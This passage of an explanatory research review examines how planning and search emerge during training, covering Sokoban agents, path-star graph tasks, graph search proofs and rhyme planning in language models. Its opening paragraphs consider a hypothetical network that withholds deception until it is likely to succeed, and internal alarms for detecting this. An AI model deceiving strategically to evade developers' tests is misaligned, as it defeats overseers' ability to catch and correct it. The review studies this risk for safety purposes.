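Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has worried that dangerous abilities such as deception could appear abruptly. A network that developers test regularly during training could then make no attempt to deceive in one test and be highly skilled at deception by the next. The developers would not see the clumsy deception they might have hoped to see first.

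Nanda calls this highly speculative and points out that deception may depend on many circuits, in which case the ability could still develop gradually. Whether it does depends on how the circuits combine. Suppose there are ten, and each forms abruptly at a different time. If each one handles a tenth of the situations, the ability grows in ten small steps. If every situation requires all ten, the ability won't appear in tests until the last one forms.

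A gradual change could also help developers prevent deception. If they catch and penalise most clumsy attempts, the early steps towards skilled deception will raise the loss, and gradient descent will tend to avoid them. But this protection could fail if a network learned to plan and persuade through harmless tasks. Its planner might then reject deception as too risky for most of training and choose it only once it was likely to succeed. The deceptive behaviour would then begin suddenly, even though the abilities behind it had grown gradually.

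Measurements inside the network might reveal such abilities while the behaviour still looks harmless. The forecasts for induction heads show that this can work when researchers know which part forms first, but the alarm in those experiments failed when that part had another use.

This is a serious difficulty for planners, because the separate uses of the parts make a gradual route plausible. A model of consequences will probably form in any network that has to predict a complicated environment, so finding one is only weak evidence that a planner will follow. An alarm triggered by connections between the parts would be more specific. To test for these connections, researchers could alter a predicted result at each checkpoint and measure whether the network's choice changes. The choice would change only once the parts had begun to work together, so this alarm would probably come later than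 one triggered by the parts themselves.

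## What trained networks that plan or search show

Networks that learn the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error form plans internally and act on them, so networks can learn something close to planning without being explicitly trained to plan. It is less clear how this ability develops, because researchers have mostly examined these networks after training. Path-finding tasks on graphs provide some evidence, since a small change to the training can determine whether a network learns to look ahead at all.

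### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, usually four of each in these experiments. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents play many levels, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that leads to reward. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure.

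Guez and colleagues introduced the network design in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps a grid of internal numbers that lines up with the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries these numbers over from one move to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans. Each probe used the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. These probes did far better than others that saw only what was on the square. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computed, and some disappeared when they turned out to be blocked.

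To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. They changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. The agent then took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size did this in about 30 per cent of cases. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

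The plans also improve with extra computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still at the start of levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor. When the corridors were 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting. To do the same with corridors of 4, 10 and 14 squares, it needed to wait one, two and three moves respectively.

Agents even learn to gain this time by walking in circles before they touch a box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that half of these circles begin by about the fourth move. Making the agent wait six moves before it started removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent's plans were also less accurate than usual when a circle began, and improved faster than usual during it. The agent loses 0.1 points with every move, so training must have favoured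 the circles because the better plans gained more points than the extra moves lost.

### Whether the agent compares its options

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network could produce one without weighing it against others. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal score for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later examined the weights directly and found a mechanism with more of the features of a search:

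1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking the first square of a possible route.
2. Others extend each route by a square at a time, going straight on where possible and turning where not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a route, erasing it.
4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

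When the researchers deleted the weights through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active. They also found the weights for extending routes and for competition in four other trained networks. In another test, erasing the stored values in the 59 channels (grids of internal numbers) that hold routes reduced the share of solved levels by about 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by about 10 per cent.

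*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer, which seems reasonable if the term is read fairly loosely. The network represents possible pushes, tracks where they lead and selects among them, but it doesn't calculate the reward for each route. It tends to select short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, which leaves the alternatives less time to grow. The step penalty shaped this tendency during training, but the route channels contain no count of steps.

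Evidence from chess is less complete. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also examined a finished network, the one used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves during the first 50 million of a 250-million-move training run. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 levels the agent could solve only if it first waited five moves. Probe accuracy and the number of such levels rose together. The agent reliably benefited from waiting only once its plans had become fairly accurate. Its ability to improve a plan while waiting also appeared early in training.

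Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a longer period. They measured how much waiting for eight moves raised the agent's success rate. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It kept growing on hard levels until about 200 million steps, but slowly declined on medium levels. They suggest that the agent had learned when to take its own thinking time on medium levels.

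These results make a sudden late appearance of planning unlikely, but they are weak evidence that it grows early. Bush and colleagues compare the plans with the benefit the agent gets from waiting, which is itself a sign of planning, and Taufeeque and colleagues track only that benefit through training. Comparing the plans with the share of levels the agent solves without waiting would better test whether the plans form before the agent starts to win. Each level is also scored only as solved or unsolved, so a steadily improving plan could appear to bring a benefit only late in training. The probes predict what the agent will do at each checkpoint, so their accuracy may rise partly because the agent's behaviour becomes more regular.

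Sokoban does seem to suit gradual learning. Marking a push towards a nearby target can earn a point before the network can plan any further. Each of the network's three layers applies the same small sets of weights to every square and reuses them three times per move, so once the network can extend a route by one square, it can repeat that step to extend it further. Longer routes then solve harder levels, so each extension would help, as each extra check did in the earlier four-door example. But this is an inference from the trained network's mechanism and the rewards.

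Planning may not depend on the network's favourable design, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a ResNet, a more standard image network that doesn't carry its internal state from move to move.

### A shortcut that removes the need to look ahead

Training can also fail to produce very simple planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to find paths in a path-star graph, which has several separate arms leading out from a centre. The network receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the connections, and must write the path from the centre to the goal.

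Suppose the arms are 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→4, and the goal is 4. The right answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. At 5, the network can't reliably choose between 8 and 3 without looking ahead. It could find the right step by tracing the path back from the goal, from 4 to 7 to 3 to 5, because each point has only one connection leading into it.

Networks don't learn this under ordinary next-token training, because at each step their input includes the correct answer so far. To predict 7, a network already has the 3 before it and only has to find the connection that starts at 3. It can predict the 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once a network has learned the cheat, only the first step still trains it to look ahead.

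That reward is also all or nothing, as in parity. The network needs a chain of lookups to find the first step, and one wrong lookup makes the result useless. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 works. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that, under certain assumptions, the search time therefore grows exponentially with path length.

The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape, including GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal, which confirms that they had learned the cheat.

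Perfect training accuracy with chance performance on new graphs looks like the start of grokking, so Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs. Those networks still didn't generalise. This makes a moderately delayed jump unlikely, though some jumps in modular arithmetic came much later.

### What restores learning on the same graphs

Two changes to the training made the task learnable, at least in some cases. One was to reverse the answer, so that the network writes 4, 7, 3, 5, which even networks trained from scratch could learn to do. But each step is then a simple lookup, so their success shows that they can trace a path backwards, not that they can plan ahead.

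In the other, more informative change, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the answer in its original order but replaced the revealed part with blank symbols, so the network had to predict every point from the graph alone. In most cases the networks failed to learn even the training examples, but on some easier graphs they learned the task and generalised. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for the points nearest the goal and later for those further back.

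This order suggests why the change works. The point just before the goal takes one lookup to find, the point before that takes two, and so on. The network still needs the same chain of lookups to find the first step, but now each extra lookup lowers the loss on another part of the answer, much as each new input lowers the loss on a staircase function.

Later work has mostly confirmed the failure and found more ways around it:

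| Study | Change to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) | Predict several upcoming symbols at once | Succeeds with two arms, where next-token training fails |
| *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) | Also predict the order in which symbols will appear | Perfect on a graph with five arms of length five, where predicting several symbols fails |
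| *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) | Also predict the network's own next internal state | Close to 100 per cent on every graph shape tested |
| *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) | Fill in missing symbols in any order | Near-perfect, although some runs stagnate |

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, because it persists with sufficient data. But *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained this way on a different path-finding task did carry information about points well beyond the next one. On artificial grammars, where looking ahead matters less, the information covered only the next few symbols. So whether next-token training teaches a network to look ahead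 seems to depend on which shortcuts the task allows.

### Search on larger graphs

Star graphs are easy to solve backwards, but most graphs have branches and dead ends in both directions. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that transformers can learn to search more general graphs if the training examples are well chosen. The network stores, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, joining pairs of four-step routes gives eight-step routes.

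As the graphs grew, however, the networks had more trouble learning the task, and making the networks larger didn't help. Letting them write intermediate steps didn't solve the problem either. A mechanism that forms gradually on small problems may therefore not form on large ones.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, provided that the shortest path between any two connected points has at most $3^L$ steps, or nine steps with two layers. Graphs within this limit push training towards the general algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. In their experiments, removing the graphs beyond the limit from the training data let ordinary transformers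 learn the exact algorithm.

This supports part of the argument against planners developing gradually, since hard examples can strengthen a direct rule and weaken search. It also shows that the reverse can happen when the examples suit the network.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, describe in detail how a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. The transformer writes down every move, so it can read where it has already been. One attention head favours unvisited points reachable from the current one, and another favours going back.

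Ma and Sojoudi prove that under gradient flow the main weights for moving forward grow like $2\ln t$ and those for going back like $\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Training ten times as long adds about 4.6 to the first and 2.3 to the second. The forward head therefore gains a lead, so the network goes back only when no unvisited branch is left.

In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 points, the network chose correctly in most situations from about time 40, but got the last ones right only at about time 20,000. In these late cases, the current point also had a connection back to the previous one, so both heads gave some support to going back. The weights grew steadily throughout, but the network's choice in such a case changes only when the forward head's lead becomes large enough.

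Training built only part of that mechanism. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and much of the second in advance, and trained only the weights that determine where the second layer attends. They also chose the training graphs carefully and supplied the correct next move at each step, so the network learned to carry out a search that its training examples already demonstrated.

### Planning a word before writing it

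Language models can plan in writing, much as Ma and Sojoudi's network writes down its search. They can also plan within a single pass, the computation that produces one token, but then the plan has to fit into a fixed number of layers and nobody can read it in the output. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) points out that planning within a pass is hard to study because reinforcement learning usually lets a model move its reasoning into writing. Current models complete long tasks that plainly require planning, but it is uncertain how much of that planning happens internally and how training builds the internal part.

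The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, writes rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model had picked a possible ending in advance, and that choice affected the words before it.

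In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a plan for a later word must both cause that word to appear (forward planning) and shape the words before it so that it fits (backward planning). They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant".

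The two smallest models always chose "a". Among the middle models, larger ones did better, and the model with 14 billion weights correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. But models that often failed also had features for the planned word, and strengthening these features fivefold made the models choose "an" much more often. When the models with 4 and 8 billion weights failed, far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded. This looks like a mechanism that exists in a weak form before it works reliably, though the comparison is between models of different sizes rather than stages of training.

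Rhyming couplets were harder. In the larger models, changing the features for the rhyme often changed the final word, but the rest of the line didn't clearly change to fit the new rhyme. Forward planning therefore seems to improve before backward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) used other measures and found some planning for rhymes even in the smallest models it tested, though it was weaker than in larger ones.

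*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that finding information about a plan in a model's state is not enough to establish that the model uses it. Ma and Rui tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In each family, linear probes were better at predicting a couplet's rhyme from the model's state at the line break in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the replacement changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they were still using the last word of the first line.

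In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The other large models also had rhyme information there but did not use it. If information can also go unused during training, a probe could detect a plan long before the model starts using it, or even if the model never does.

### Why language models might learn to plan

Some apparent planning may be a by-product of predicting the next token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested this by training models in which the computation at each position could be optimised only for the next token. At the size of GPT-2, this restriction did little harm, so normally trained models of that size seem to do little computation specifically to prepare for later tokens. Information that helped predict the next token was probably useful later anyway. The restriction mattered more in larger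 models. This is consistent with parts of a network first forming for an immediate use and training later adapting them for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must learn both to choose a word and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs between tasks. Models may therefore first use up simpler ways of lowering their loss. Next-token training also limits the penalty for planning badly. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its loss is higher on that token, but training then supplies the "an" and the model can predict "accountant" as if it had planned correctly. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model would have to continue from its mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen expect this kind of training to put more pressure on models to plan.

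None of these language-model studies tracks planning across the checkpoints of a training run. The differences between model sizes suggest that planning develops gradually during training, but they can't establish it. A large model might pass through the stages that smaller models show at the end of their training, or it might acquire the mechanism in a different order.

### How the cases compare

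| Case | Does partial progress pay? | Outcome | Evidence about how it formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Probably: each box earns a point, and levels differ in difficulty | The agent plans | Plans and the benefit from waiting appear together, early in training |
| Path-star graph, next-token training | Not for the first step, once the network has learned the cheat | Chance performance | Training accuracy becomes perfect, but test accuracy stays at chance |
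| Path-star graph, answer concealed | Yes, one point at a time from the goal | Success on some easier graphs | Points near the goal come first |
| Depth-first search in writing | Yes, training grades every move | Success on new graphs | Known in detail, but only for part of the network |
| Article choice and rhyme in language models | Probably, by a small amount | More planning in larger models | Comparisons between sizes only |

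Planning appeared where partial progress probably helped, and failed to appear where a shortcut removed that benefit. The path-star experiments are the strongest evidence that this pattern is not a coincidence, because the graphs stay the same and only the training changes. The Sokoban and language model results add little to the comparison because they differ from the path-star experiments in too many other ways.

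Partial gains aren't enough by themselves, though. Concealing the answer failed on most of the path-star graphs, and transformers struggled with large graphs even when they could write out their steps. The path-star failure also doesn't show that planners need a reward for every part. That task requires a long chain of lookups that are useless until all are right, and the small networks described earlier did learn mechanisms with two or three parts that were useful only together.

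The Sokoban agents offer the best chance to test directly whether a planner forms through useful intermediate stages, because researchers know which weights start, extend, erase and choose between routes. They could delete each of these four groups of weights in turn at every early checkpoint and measure how much reward the agent loses. If extending routes already helped before the agent could choose between them, the planner would have formed through useful intermediate stages. If deleting any one group made no difference until all four were present, training must have built them for some reason other than their individual contributions to reward.
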